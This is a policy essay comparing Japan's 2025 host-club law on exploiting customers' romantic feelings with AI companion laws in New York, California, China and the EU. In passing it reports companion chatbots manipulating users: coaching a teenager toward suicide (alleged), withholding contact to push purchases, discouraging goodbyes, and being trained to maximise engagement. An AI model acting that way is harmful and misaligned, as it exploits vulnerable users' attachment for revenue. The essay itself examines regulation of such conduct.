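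None of these measures limits the hours a customer can spend on a flat-rate plan. To address this, some lawmakers have turned to break reminders in chatbots. Japan's 2025 law on host clubs also restricts how hosts use a customer's feelings to increase the bill.

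## Rules on using affection to sell

Since 28 June 2025, Japan's law on amusement businesses has forbidden clubs to exploit a customer's romantic feelings in certain ways to make her order, such as having a host threaten to leave her if she doesn't. A spending cap would apply equally to a customer who orders champagne because of such a threat and one who orders it because she likes it.

The National Police Agency convened an expert panel in July 2024 to look into host clubs. In December the panel called for strict restrictions and warned that pushing indebted customers into prostitution causes "serious mental and physical harm", The Japan Times reported. Both chambers of parliament then passed the amendment unanimously, according to Unseen Japan's *Japan Tried to End the Host Club to Sex Work Pipeline*. The amendment also applies to hostess clubs and to theme cafés where male staff entertain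 customers, according to the National Police Agency's poster *悪質ホストクラブ対策の法律ができました*.

### Duties and crimes

Japanese Law Translation's official outline, *Bill to Partially Amend the Act on Control and Improvement*, distinguishes between crimes and the duties that come with a club's licence. Kagoshima Prefecture's police briefing, *風俗営業等の規制及び業務の適正化に関する法律の一部改正* (2025), gives the penalties.

| Conduct | Status | Penalty |
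|---|---|---|
| Misleading a customer about charges | Licensing duty | Action against the licence |
| Exploiting romantic feelings to get an order | Licensing duty | Action against the licence |
| Serving things before the customer orders them | Licensing duty | Action against the licence |
| Intimidating a customer into ordering or paying | Crime | Up to six months in prison or ¥1 million |
| Using threats or enticement to demand that she do sex work to pay | Crime | Up to six months in prison or ¥1 million |
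| Paying for the referral of a worker (sex businesses) | Crime | Up to six months in prison or ¥1 million |
| Running a club without a licence | Crime | Up to five years in prison or ¥10 million, and ¥300 million for a company |

*The Independent* mentions fines of up to £1.5 million alongside the ban on emotional pressure, but that maximum applies to companies in cases such as unlicensed operation. A club that exploits a customer's feelings will usually receive an instruction to change its conduct. If it disobeys, it faces suspension under criteria such as Okayama Prefecture's *風俗営業等の規制及び業務の適正化等に関する法律に基づく指示及び措置命令の基準*.

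The National Police Agency's regulatory assessment, *規制の事前評価書* (2025), explains the division between crimes and licensing duties. The law makes conduct a crime if it damages public morals directly or is almost certain to. Licensing duties cover conduct that doesn't cause such damage by itself but needs controlling to prevent it. This keeps flirtation out of the criminal courts, which seems wise, but it also means a host can't go to prison merely for exploiting a customer's love to sell champagne.

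### What a host may still say

The law is much narrower than the ban on fake romance that news reports often describe. It applies only when a customer has feelings for a host and wrongly believes that he returns them. The host must know this and take advantage of it by telling her either that their relationship will end unless she orders, or that he needs her order to avoid a demotion or a similar setback at work. His words must also leave her too troubled to decide freely, and she must order as a result.

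Pseudo-romance without such a demand therefore remains legal. Yoshi, the host at Fantasy who phoned customers and asked them just to stop by, would probably have been safe. He would have been at greater risk of breaking the rule when he said that his sales were short and he had nobody else to turn to. Under the police guidance published by Kyoto Prefecture, a host can break the rule without calling the order indispensable if his whole approach conveys the same urgency. Daisuke could still leave a customer with the junior hosts until she ordered a bottle to bring him back, as long as nobody threatened her with the end of the relationship.

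The guidance is more generous to customers in other ways. It counts admiration as well as love, so it also covers devoted fans. If a customer says she has only a certain amount of cash and the host replies that this is fine, he may have misled her about charges by implying that the club will stop serving her once she reaches that amount. Building a champagne tower before a customer orders one, so that she reluctantly accepts it, can also break the rules.

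A host may be guilty of touting, which was already illegal, if he meets a woman on a dating app, hides his purpose and invites her to the club once they are a couple. This matters because much of the seduction now happens before the first visit.

The law regulates licensed businesses that entertain customers over food and drink, so it may not cover a performer who sells time with himself after a concert. News On Japan's *Inside Japan's Men's Underground Idol Scene* describes a grey zone in which some male performers earn large sums from intimate services for fans.

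### Proving what somebody felt

The romance rule applies only if the customer was mistaken about the host's feelings, so a host could defend himself by saying that he really did love her. But if he was courting other customers in the same way, the guidance allows investigators to infer that he did not really love her and that he knew she was mistaken.

The test is practical, but it oddly allows a host to tell a customer to buy champagne or lose him if he loves her, and forbids it if he is pretending. She feels the same pressure in both cases. The test also doesn't protect a customer who knows that the romance is an act but can't bear to lose it, so it leaves out many of the people ethnographers met in these trades.

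Japan's consumer law has used a similar test since a 2018 amendment, which lets people cancel contracts that sellers won by exploiting their affection. Osaka Prefecture's *悪質ホストクラブに関する問題について* suggests proving such a case with messages, diaries, notes, what the customer told friends at the time, or evidence that the seller used the same approach on others. Osaka's consumer advice offices received only about 20 enquiries of any kind about host clubs each year, so few customers there seem to have sought this remedy.

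No published case appears to show a club losing its licence, or even receiving an instruction, solely for exploiting romantic feelings. Such cases may exist, because the national totals don't separate penalties by type of breach. The reported arrests involve sex work. In August 2025, a 20-year-old host in Fukuoka used sweet talk in social media messages to press a customer to earn money for her bill through prostitution, and police arrested him that November, according to the National Police Agency's *売買春の防止に関する警察の取組* (2026). A year later, Tokyo police arrested a former host and a scout, alleging that the host had promised a woman he met on a dating app that they could travel together if he made enough in sales, according to News On Japan's *Kabukicho Host Promises Romantic Getaway to Lure Woman*.

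The Fukuoka messages were useful evidence because they contained the demand. Unseen Japan, summarizing an analysis by the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun, reports that hosts have since moved more of their courtship to voice and video calls, which leave no such record. They also use milder phrases, such as "I want to see you".

An AI companion would be easier to investigate, because the company can keep every message and an investigator could quickly show that the same software had declared its love to thousands of people. But requiring a mistaken belief would exclude users like the man who was moved when ChatGPT said it wanted to cook for him, although he knew "she" was virtual. A rule against threatening to end the relationship unless the user pays would be simpler to enforce if it applied regardless of what the user believed.

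### Japan did not ban the tab

The law did not stop clubs from letting customers drink on credit, although some reports, including one by SoraNews24, say it did. The official outline lists no such ban, and the police guidance treats paying later as one way of settling a bill. The law forbids intimidating the customer to collect the money, for instance by shouting at her. In August 2026, hosts in Osaka were still collecting signatures for a ban on tabs, according to News On Japan's *Petition to Ban Customer Tabs in Osaka's Host Clubs*.

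The confusion may come from a promise the clubs made. In December 2023, 19 owners who together ran most of Kabuki-chō's host clubs pledged to turn away customers under 20 from January and to end deferred payment by April 2024, The Japan Times reported. Osaka's clubs were not part of the pledge. The opposition Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan said in 2024 that it could not confirm that the promise to end deferred payment had worked.

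A club can keep such a promise without reducing anyone's debt. Unseen Japan reports that in some clubs the host now takes over the bill, so the customer owes him rather than the club. Other hosts and scouts get customers to borrow from illegal lenders before they come in. The ban on intimidation also covers a host collecting money he has advanced for a customer, but it doesn't limit how much he can advance.

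A club can still lose its licence over credit in an extreme case. Tokyo officials permanently closed one club for trapping women in debt, according to Unseen Japan's *Japan Host Club Shut Down for Trapping Women In Debt*.

### Black tape over the champions

The most visible change came when police reinterpreted an older rule on advertising. In June 2025, they told clubs not to advertise hosts' sales figures or titles such as "Champion", "God" and "Legend", or to urge customers to support a particular host, according to Tokyo Weekender. Clubs in Kabuki-chō taped over the banned words on their billboards.

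The police reasoned that the rankings made customers want to spend heavily to move a host they liked up the list. One host told a Japanese broadcaster that customers would be harder to motivate if they couldn't see the results of their spending. Unseen Japan says the restriction doesn't cover online advertising, though Tokyo Weekender found that clubs had removed the rankings from their own websites too.

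But the restriction covers only advertising, so a club can still rank its hosts indoors, as Fantasy did. Hosts who want help from their regular customers can still tell them about the ranking. Removing the billboards may discourage newcomers more than it restrains a woman already trying to keep her host at number one.

### Half a year of figures

Japanese police took action against 143 people over malicious host-club practices in 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025* (2026). Authorities imposed 251 administrative penalties on clubs, and people consulted the police 2,369 times.

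| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accused | 207 | 143 | −31% |
| Administrative penalties | 707 | 251 | −64% |
| Consultations with police | 2,776 | 2,369 | −15% |

The law was in force for only about half of 2025, and annual totals can't show whether the falls came before or after it began. If consultations continued at the 2024 rate until the end of June, they must have dropped by 29% in the second half of the year. If they declined steadily from January, the law may have contributed little to the decline.

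The fall in penalties must have begun before the law. Even if officials imposed all 251 of the 2025 penalties by the end of June, that would still be fewer than half the 2024 total, or about 354.

An earlier crackdown probably explains part of it. In November and December 2023, police in 33 prefectures inspected 729 clubs, and the authorities issued five suspension orders and 198 instructions, according to the Constitutional Democratic Party. Clubs that then put up proper price lists gave inspectors less to penalise later. The National Police Agency counts 436 people accused from 2023 to 2025, and subtracting the figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves only 86 for 2023. Police were therefore unusually busy in 2024, which makes it a poor baseline for judging the law. Consultations also remained higher in 2025 than in 2021 or 2022, when there were just over 2,000 a year.

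More recent evidence from Tokyo is discouraging, though limited. A year after the law took effect, the city's police had made one arrest under the new provisions, according to Unseen Japan. They had arrested more than 30 women for street prostitution since January 2026, and nearly 40% of them said they were paying off host-club debts, about the same share as in 2023. But the recent figure represents only about a dozen women, and the number arrested depends on how often the police patrol.

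The National Police Agency plans to review the law within five years, partly by counting penalties and arrests. Those counts could fall because hosts behave better or because they hide their methods better, and the police and their critics already disagree over which has happened. The clubs' accounts would be more informative, because they would show whether the largest monthly bills are shrinking and how much of each bill a host has advanced.

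### Changing what the seller earns

Section 25657 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids bars to pay anyone a commission for encouraging customers to buy alcohol. It also forbids them to employ anyone for that purpose, so an owner can't replace the commission with a wage and a sales quota. Because the law regulates pay and employment, enforcing it doesn't require proving what anyone felt. Breaking the law is a misdemeanour, and the bar can lose its liquor licence.

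In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the ban removes a reward for selling that draws effort away from looking after the customer. To enforce it, an investigator needs payroll records or an undercover visit, not evidence of what a hostess felt. But the ban covers only drinks, so a club can still reward a dancer for selling private dances, and she can use the same charm to sell them. There are no good figures on how much the ban has changed customers' spending.

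In Kabuki-chō, such a rule would end hosts' commissions on drinks. Japan made a smaller change to pay, banning sex businesses from paying for referrals, directly or through someone else. The National Police Agency's *規制の事前評価書* (2025) assesses this ban separately. A host or scout who earned a fee when a customer took sex work had a reason to want her in debt.

The ban removes the referral fee but not the host's larger financial interest in a customer's sex work, which is the money she then spends on him. If Akemi's host kept half of the $8,000 she spent on him in one month, he made $4,000 from her sex work without any referral fee.

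### What a therapist owes a client

Psychotherapists also charge for an hour of close attention, remember what the client said last week and may lose income when she leaves. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* forbids them to exploit clients. They must end therapy when the client clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Before therapy ends, they should normally prepare her and suggest other help where appropriate. The code also bars them from paying colleagues simply for referring clients.

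The psychologists' code forbids sex with a current client outright. A psychologist cannot defend himself by saying that he truly loves the client, whereas a host who says the same about a customer might escape Japan's romance rule. The psychologists' rule is much easier to apply because it doesn't depend on whether the feelings are sincere.

American states back these duties with licences. A psychologist usually needs a doctorate and supervised practice, studies ethics during training, and keeps records that an investigator can examine. A client can complain to the state board without hiring a lawyer, and the board can stop the psychologist from practising. In Japan the club, not the host, holds the licence, so a host whose club is closed can look for work at another. Hosts may also get training. Gen, a critic of the clubs quoted by The Independent, says they use a manual to target women.

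Licences don't prevent all abuse. The psychologist Kenneth Pope pooled eight national surveys of American therapists and found that roughly 7% of the men and under 2% of the women admitted having sex with a client. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to under-report misconduct. The duty to end treatment is even harder to enforce, because the therapist who judges whether more sessions would help is also paid for them. A life coach can sell similar conversations without a licence.

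Part of the therapist's duty also depends on treatment having an aim. A woman who goes to a host club for fun isn't trying to recover from anything, so her host can't judge when she has finished. But the duty to stop when the service is harming the client would make sense in any of these trades. A host who knows that a customer has taken up sex work to pay him can tell that the service is harming her.

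### Safeguards that hardly exist

Host clubs have little obligation to ask whether a regular can afford her bills. Japanese law bars clubs from imposing debts on their staff that far exceed what the staff can repay, because such debts can trap workers in prostitution. In 2024, the Constitutional Democratic Party proposed a similar protection for customers, which would have required clubs to take steps to prevent debts out of proportion to a customer's means. The law that parliament passed a year later doesn't include this requirement. Licensed consumer lenders in Japan generally can't lend someone more than a third of her annual income in total, but host-club tabs don't count toward that limit.

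Checking customers for financial trouble is feasible, and British online gambling companies already do it. Since February 2025, they have had to look for public signs, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. Checks would be harder for host clubs, because many customers pay in cash and may not want to show identification. Some clubs already ask for a health insurance card, though Unseen Japan says they do it to spot undercover police.

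Self-exclusion, in which a customer asks a business in advance to refuse her, is just as rare. In Britain, a gambler can register once with GAMSTOP, which blocks her from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years. The closest equivalent in the older trades was the right to have the phone company block premium-rate numbers. Host clubs have no register like GAMSTOP. A customer can ask her host not to contact her, but he loses money if he complies.

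The law requires businesses to refuse customers mainly when they are underage or drunk. Japanese clubs may not admit customers under 18, but a 15-year-old visited one Tokyo club about ten times in 2023 and ran up charges of ¥6 million, according to The Japan Times. California forbids bars from serving anyone who is obviously drunk. Japan's expert panel had suggested regulating the sale of expensive drinks to people who can't make sound decisions. But the closest provision in the amendment covers only items the customer hasn't ordered, so a host may still take a ¥500,000 order from a woman too drunk to add up her bill.

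Help with leaving host clubs comes almost entirely from the state. Kumamoto Prefecture's *悪質ホストクラブにおける被害の未然防止に向けた効果的な広報啓発等の推進について* (2025) tells police to warn new students and employees about the clubs and to refer women in difficulty to other agencies. Tosu City's *悪質なホストクラブに注意！*, a leaflet meant partly for friends and relatives to pass on, lists phone numbers for the police, consumer advice and legal help with cancelling a tab.

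In Tokyo and Osaka, police also approach women waiting for customers on the street and refer those who want support to welfare offices. Women who are arrested may still not get this help. Prosecutors received 300 cases of soliciting and similar offences in 2024 and dropped about 60% of them, according to Fukushi Shimbun's *＜売春防止法＞買う側の勧誘も規制 法務省検討会が報告書* (2026). A Justice Ministry panel found that no law provides for connecting the women in those cases with welfare services.

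## What AI companion laws have adopted

New York and California require companies that offer AI companions to have the software refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service, a duty that Japan's host clubs don't have. Lawmakers in those states and in China have also added rules on time, flattery and simulated romance, mostly to protect children. They have copied very little from the older limits on spending.

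### Lawsuits, fines and inquiries

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversation with one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death lawsuits in January 2026, which leave open whether a chatbot caused the deaths.

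Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023 and fined the company €5 million in 2025. According to Mills, the authority objected that Luka had weak age checks, lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data and was not open about how it used the data. The fine equals about 63,000 yearly Replika subscriptions at €78.99, the price the Yale Review's writer paid.

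In January 2025, three organisations complained to the FTC about Luka, alleging faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measured their chatbots' effects on children and how they made money from engagement. In such inquiries, the FTC collects information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

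Only the complaint about Luka dealt mainly with selling. Most of the other cases concerned children, suicide or both, which helps explain what lawmakers chose to regulate.

### What is in force and what is pending

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. By September 2026, twelve states had passed such laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Hawaii's is also in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. In Virginia, two bills on minors and companion chatbots failed in 2026, and legislators sent them for study (Hendrix, 2026, *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*).

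California and New York have since passed stricter laws to protect children. The main duties in California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, take effect on 1 July 2027. New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

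Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service explain that the European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, although its general laws on AI, platforms and data may apply. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require safer design of companions and general chatbots that minors can use. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

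The table includes the American provisions that start in 2027.

| | Closest older rule | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Price message before a 900 call | When users could mistake the chatbot for a person | Daily and every three hours | Always |
| Time | China's limits on minors' gaming | Minors: one hour a session and two a day by default | No limit | Reminder every two hours; optional limits for minors |
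| Spending | British £40 limit on each call | No cap | No cap | No cap; guardians can restrict minors' purchases |
| Emotional pressure | Japan's rule on exploiting romantic feelings | Minors only | Minors only | All ages |
| Minors' access | British ban on chatlines for under-18s | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed without twelve "unsafe" features | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Crisis response | None found | Referral, all ages | Referral, all ages | Help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
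| Leaving | Refunds for unused dance lessons | Measures against discouraging minors' breaks | No direct rule | Service must stop when the user asks |
| Dependent adults | British duty towards vulnerable customers | No specific duty | No specific duty | Warnings for users who seem dependent; guidance for the elderly |

For the first half of 2027, California may have no rule requiring companies to remind minors to take breaks. SB 243 requires companies to give this reminder at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. SB 1119 deletes that duty, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives no delayed starting date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the duty would end on 1 January 2027 unless another law preserves it.

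### Who can go to court

Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation, including an adult, can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. To qualify, a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

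New York's attorney general enforces both laws. An earlier version of S9051B also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that such suits would expose companies to unquantifiable risks, and the legislature removed the provision. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and lets a court order a company to destroy algorithms it trained on unlawfully obtained data.

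China's regulators can fine a company or suspend its service, and for a large company suspension is the greater threat. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm.

### Notices and timers

New York's 2025 law requires companies to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), the law requires this notice when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. In Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the state describes this as a way to "interrupt extended use", but the law doesn't require companies to pause the conversation or suggest a break.

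The three-hour timer will rarely matter if other apps resemble those that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Conversations in which users expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, so someone could have five of them in a day without setting it off. Even when it goes off, most users already know the information it gives.

SB 1119 replaces California's timer with limits that only a parent can change. By default, a child can talk for one hour per session and two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, and the app can't send push notifications. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one company controls, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's app, much as a British caller could ring back after reaching £40.

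### Affection, pressure and leaving

California has come closest to a rule on using affection to sell. Under SB 1119, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This resembles Japan's ban on a host threatening to leave a customer unless she orders, but SB 1119 does not require proof that the child believed the affection was real.

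The duty doesn't cover adults, so the 23-year-old whose companion blocked her until she had used up her free messages would have no claim under it. The duty may also miss gentler sales methods, such as a character saying it would love a new coat. SB 1119 separately addresses some of these methods by requiring measures against simulated romance, excessive flattery and claims of a special understanding of the child.

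New York's list of unsafe features doesn't mention purchases, but it includes "emotional appeals", which should cover a character that pleads with a child to buy something. The law also forbids outputs that imply the chatbot has a personal relationship with the child, encourage the child to keep conversations secret, or ask questions about feelings that go beyond a direct response to what the child has written.

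China's rule on emotional pressure applies to users of every age. It bars companies from inducing dependence by excessively pleasing users and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A host's whole method might break such a rule, though regulators would have to decide when a purchase is unreasonable.

China also requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword, and forbids it from continuing the conversation to keep the user there. Hinting at "one more thing" after such a request would be illegal. It is less clear whether typing "gtg" mid-chat counts as a request. Companies must also let users copy and delete their chats, give notice before closing a service where possible, and generally get users' consent before passing their chats to someone else. A consent rule like this would have prevented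 Character.AI from transferring adults' chats without asking them, unless another law allowed it.

### Spending remains uncapped

None of these laws limits how much an adult can spend on an AI companion. An adult in New York, California or China could still spend $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend, the amount one married man spent.

China's rules for AI companions let guardians restrict what a minor spends but give adults no similar protection. The omission is surprising because the country's broadcasting regulator already makes livestreaming platforms limit every user's daily and monthly gifts. Companies must intervene if they find a user suffering a major financial loss, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026). Regulators could apply this to a user who loses that much on in-app purchases, although the drafters may have had fraud in mind.

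European guidelines on protecting minors online address virtual currencies, in-app purchases and practices that lead to excessive spending, according to a Commission reply published by the European Parliament (2026). The guidelines concern online platforms rather than companion apps specifically.

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have banned unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), but the enacted law has no such ban. Several other states require measures against features, such as points, that encourage minors to keep talking.

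The lack of spending caps probably reflects the cases that reached lawmakers. Parents went to court over deaths, whereas the British and Chinese limits followed complaints about enormous bills. Flat subscriptions also already limit what many users spend. Lawmakers could add a cap now, while fewer companies would lose revenue from it, before credits and gifts become a larger part of the business.

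### What companies may train a model to maximise

No law or proposal here directly restricts the signal a company uses to train its chatbot. Chai's original method, which rewarded replies that got users to write again, would not by itself break the American laws.

New York forbids chatbot outputs to children that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. The rule covers what the chatbot produces, not how the company trained it. It also depends on the guardrails the company has set. If a company has no guardrail against clingy replies when a child says goodbye, this rule doesn't forbid them, although other parts of the law might.

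China's rule is broader and prohibits companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. If regulators counted a training signal as a goal, they could forbid a company from training its model to encourage compulsive use. But a company would probably describe its goal as retention rather than addiction, and the measures don't explain how to distinguish the two.

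Chinese companies also need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' chats. This might leave them with less training data from the most intimate conversations, but they could still train on ordinary ones, and a chatbot trained with consent could be just as clingy.

The proposed KIDS Act has a similar gap. It would require companies to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". But its article on companions doesn't expressly address model training, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. A company might remove a feature, but its chatbot might have learned in training to produce the same effect through conversation.

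Audits could reveal such problems, but most specialist companion companies will not need them in California for years. SB 1119 requires audits to begin by 2029 and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. All companion apps together were on track to earn only $120 million in 2025. The exemption covers a company the size of Character.AI, but not OpenAI or Meta.

China requires a safety assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A threshold based on users suits free apps better than one based on revenue. The assessment covers training data and how long people use the service, so regulators will see figures that outside researchers rarely get.

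### Adults who become dependent

American law requires companies to give a dependent adult little more than a disclosure and, if the adult mentions suicide or self-harm, a referral. Of the two states' laws, New York's 2025 law protects adults more because it requires regular notices to all users. Neither state requires companies to detect when an adult is losing sleep or money.

In China, a company that sees signs of excessive dependence in a user must prominently remind her that she is talking to AI. Companies must also give elderly users guidance and respond promptly to their requests for help. A December 2025 draft would have banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final measures have no such ban.

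Legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise China's measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose considering mental condition as well. Their proposal makes sense because a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a healthy 75-year-old, but it would require companies to collect or infer more about users' mental health. Britain avoids some of this problem with premium-rate phone services by letting companies assess risks to groups of customers.

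Another Chinese scholar, Xin Yanyan (2026), argues that American law lets people decide what kind of artificial relationship they want and intervenes mainly over suicide and self-harm, while China regulates the relationship itself. That fairly described the American laws of 2025, but SB 1119 and S9051B have since moved American law much closer to China's approach for children.

The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act might help adults, since it is meant to address manipulative online design more widely. The draft was due in December 2026, with parliamentary work continuing through 2027, according to Telos' *Protecting children's minds*.

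### What the companies changed themselves

In September 2025, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders and inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers, and OpenAI announced parental controls. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, and in early 2026 it added selfie-based age checks.

There appears to be no independent evidence that any of these measures has improved teenagers' wellbeing. Character.AI still had more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors when it was for sale. That doesn't show that the ban failed, because some accounts may have been dormant and minors could still use other features. The study of China's gaming limits found no credible fall in heavy play, which is a reason not to assume that such restrictions work.

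Researchers could test California's time limits by comparing people just before and after their eighteenth birthdays. If daily use jumps at 18, the limits had probably been reducing it. If it doesn't, teenagers may have been evading the limits, or may not have wanted to talk for longer. Researchers would also need to measure sleep, mood and time with friends, because less use doesn't necessarily make someone better off.

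### Can anyone test for dependence?

Roeingh argues that the KIDS Act would require companies to predict when attachment will become dependency, although there is no clear boundary between the two. In one example, a companion remembers that a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. Each message seems harmless, but months of them may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of people. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may also respond differently to the same design.

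This objection is strong against a law that bans dependence without defining it, but weaker against one that lists forbidden behaviour, because a tester can check for that behaviour without deciding whether any user is dependent. For example, a tester can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count the replies that discourage leaving. If 1% of its replies do so, the test has an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

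Lists can be vague too. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the organisation thinks a chatbot's praise for a child who confides in it could be either harmless support or forbidden flattery.

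It is also unclear whether a single bad reply breaks the law. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages a day to children in New York, and one in 10,000 counts as flattery. If each of those 100 messages were a separate violation, the company could face penalties of up to $2.5 million a day. A careful company might respond by making its chatbot cold or by excluding children. California's requirement of "reasonable measures" gives companies more room for error but also makes a violation harder to prove.

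Limiting a chatbot's memory to prevent attachment can make it less safe. In New York, a chatbot may not use what a child told it about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day. The chatbot might be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn her. It could also be unable to consider suicidal thoughts she mentioned the previous night. California and the proposed KIDS Act make exceptions for safety, and New York could easily add one.

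### The cost of checking ages

To protect children differently from adults, a company must learn something about its users' ages. In New York, it must give every user the restricted version until an acceptable check shows that they are an adult, and stating their age isn't enough. A 50-year-old who refuses the check therefore also loses a companion that claims to have feelings for her.

Even an accurate age check would inconvenience many adults. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors, about the same share as among Character.AI's American accounts, and that a selfie check misclassifies 5% of minors and 5% of adults. It would let 5,000 minors through and classify 45,000 adults as minors. Those adults would make up nearly a third of the 140,000 people restricted, and they would have to prove their age in some other way.

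In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends letting parents mark a child's account once on the device, which would then signal to apps that the user is underage. This would spare adults from sending documents to each company, but would protect only children whose parents set it up. California similarly requires companies to rely first on an age signal from the operating system or app store. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately, with limited exceptions, and to offer at least one way to check age that doesn't require government identification or that preserves anonymity. These rules reduce the privacy risk but can't remove it, because users still have to trust companies to follow them.

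### Help that people may lose

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-eastern China who talks to a smart speaker every day and values its patience when she repeats a question. China's measures allow such services and encourage companionship for the elderly. Yet three major Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, have suspended customised characters, including romantic partners and simulations of dead relatives. The ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, so the companies withdrew more than that ban required.

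The suspensions show that people can lose companions even when a law allows adults to have them. For a general platform that earns little from these characters, removing them may cost less than checking ages and watching for dependence. Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying what makes a companion for adults lawful. De Freitas and colleagues measured brief relief from loneliness, which is a reason to keep companions available to adults, even though longer trials have found little lasting benefit.

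On teenagers, the industry mainly complains that the laws cover too wide a range of ages. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, noted that a 16-year-old uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old and asked New York to protect only children under 13. But that change would have excluded teenagers like Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, whose deaths prompted the laws. Different rules for different ages would answer the complaint better. California already does this to a small extent by letting users aged 16 or over return to stored conversations, provided the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

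A lonely 15-year-old may still lose support under these laws. If she can't talk to her parents, she may be willing to confide only in a chatbot that sounds affectionate. To keep the useful part of that support, California's law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. If she is at imminent risk of suicide, the company can connect her to a helpline instead of alerting her parents. The company must also try to stop the chatbot from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, so whether she is worse off will depend largely on whether the helpline or an adult she trusts can offer that support instead.
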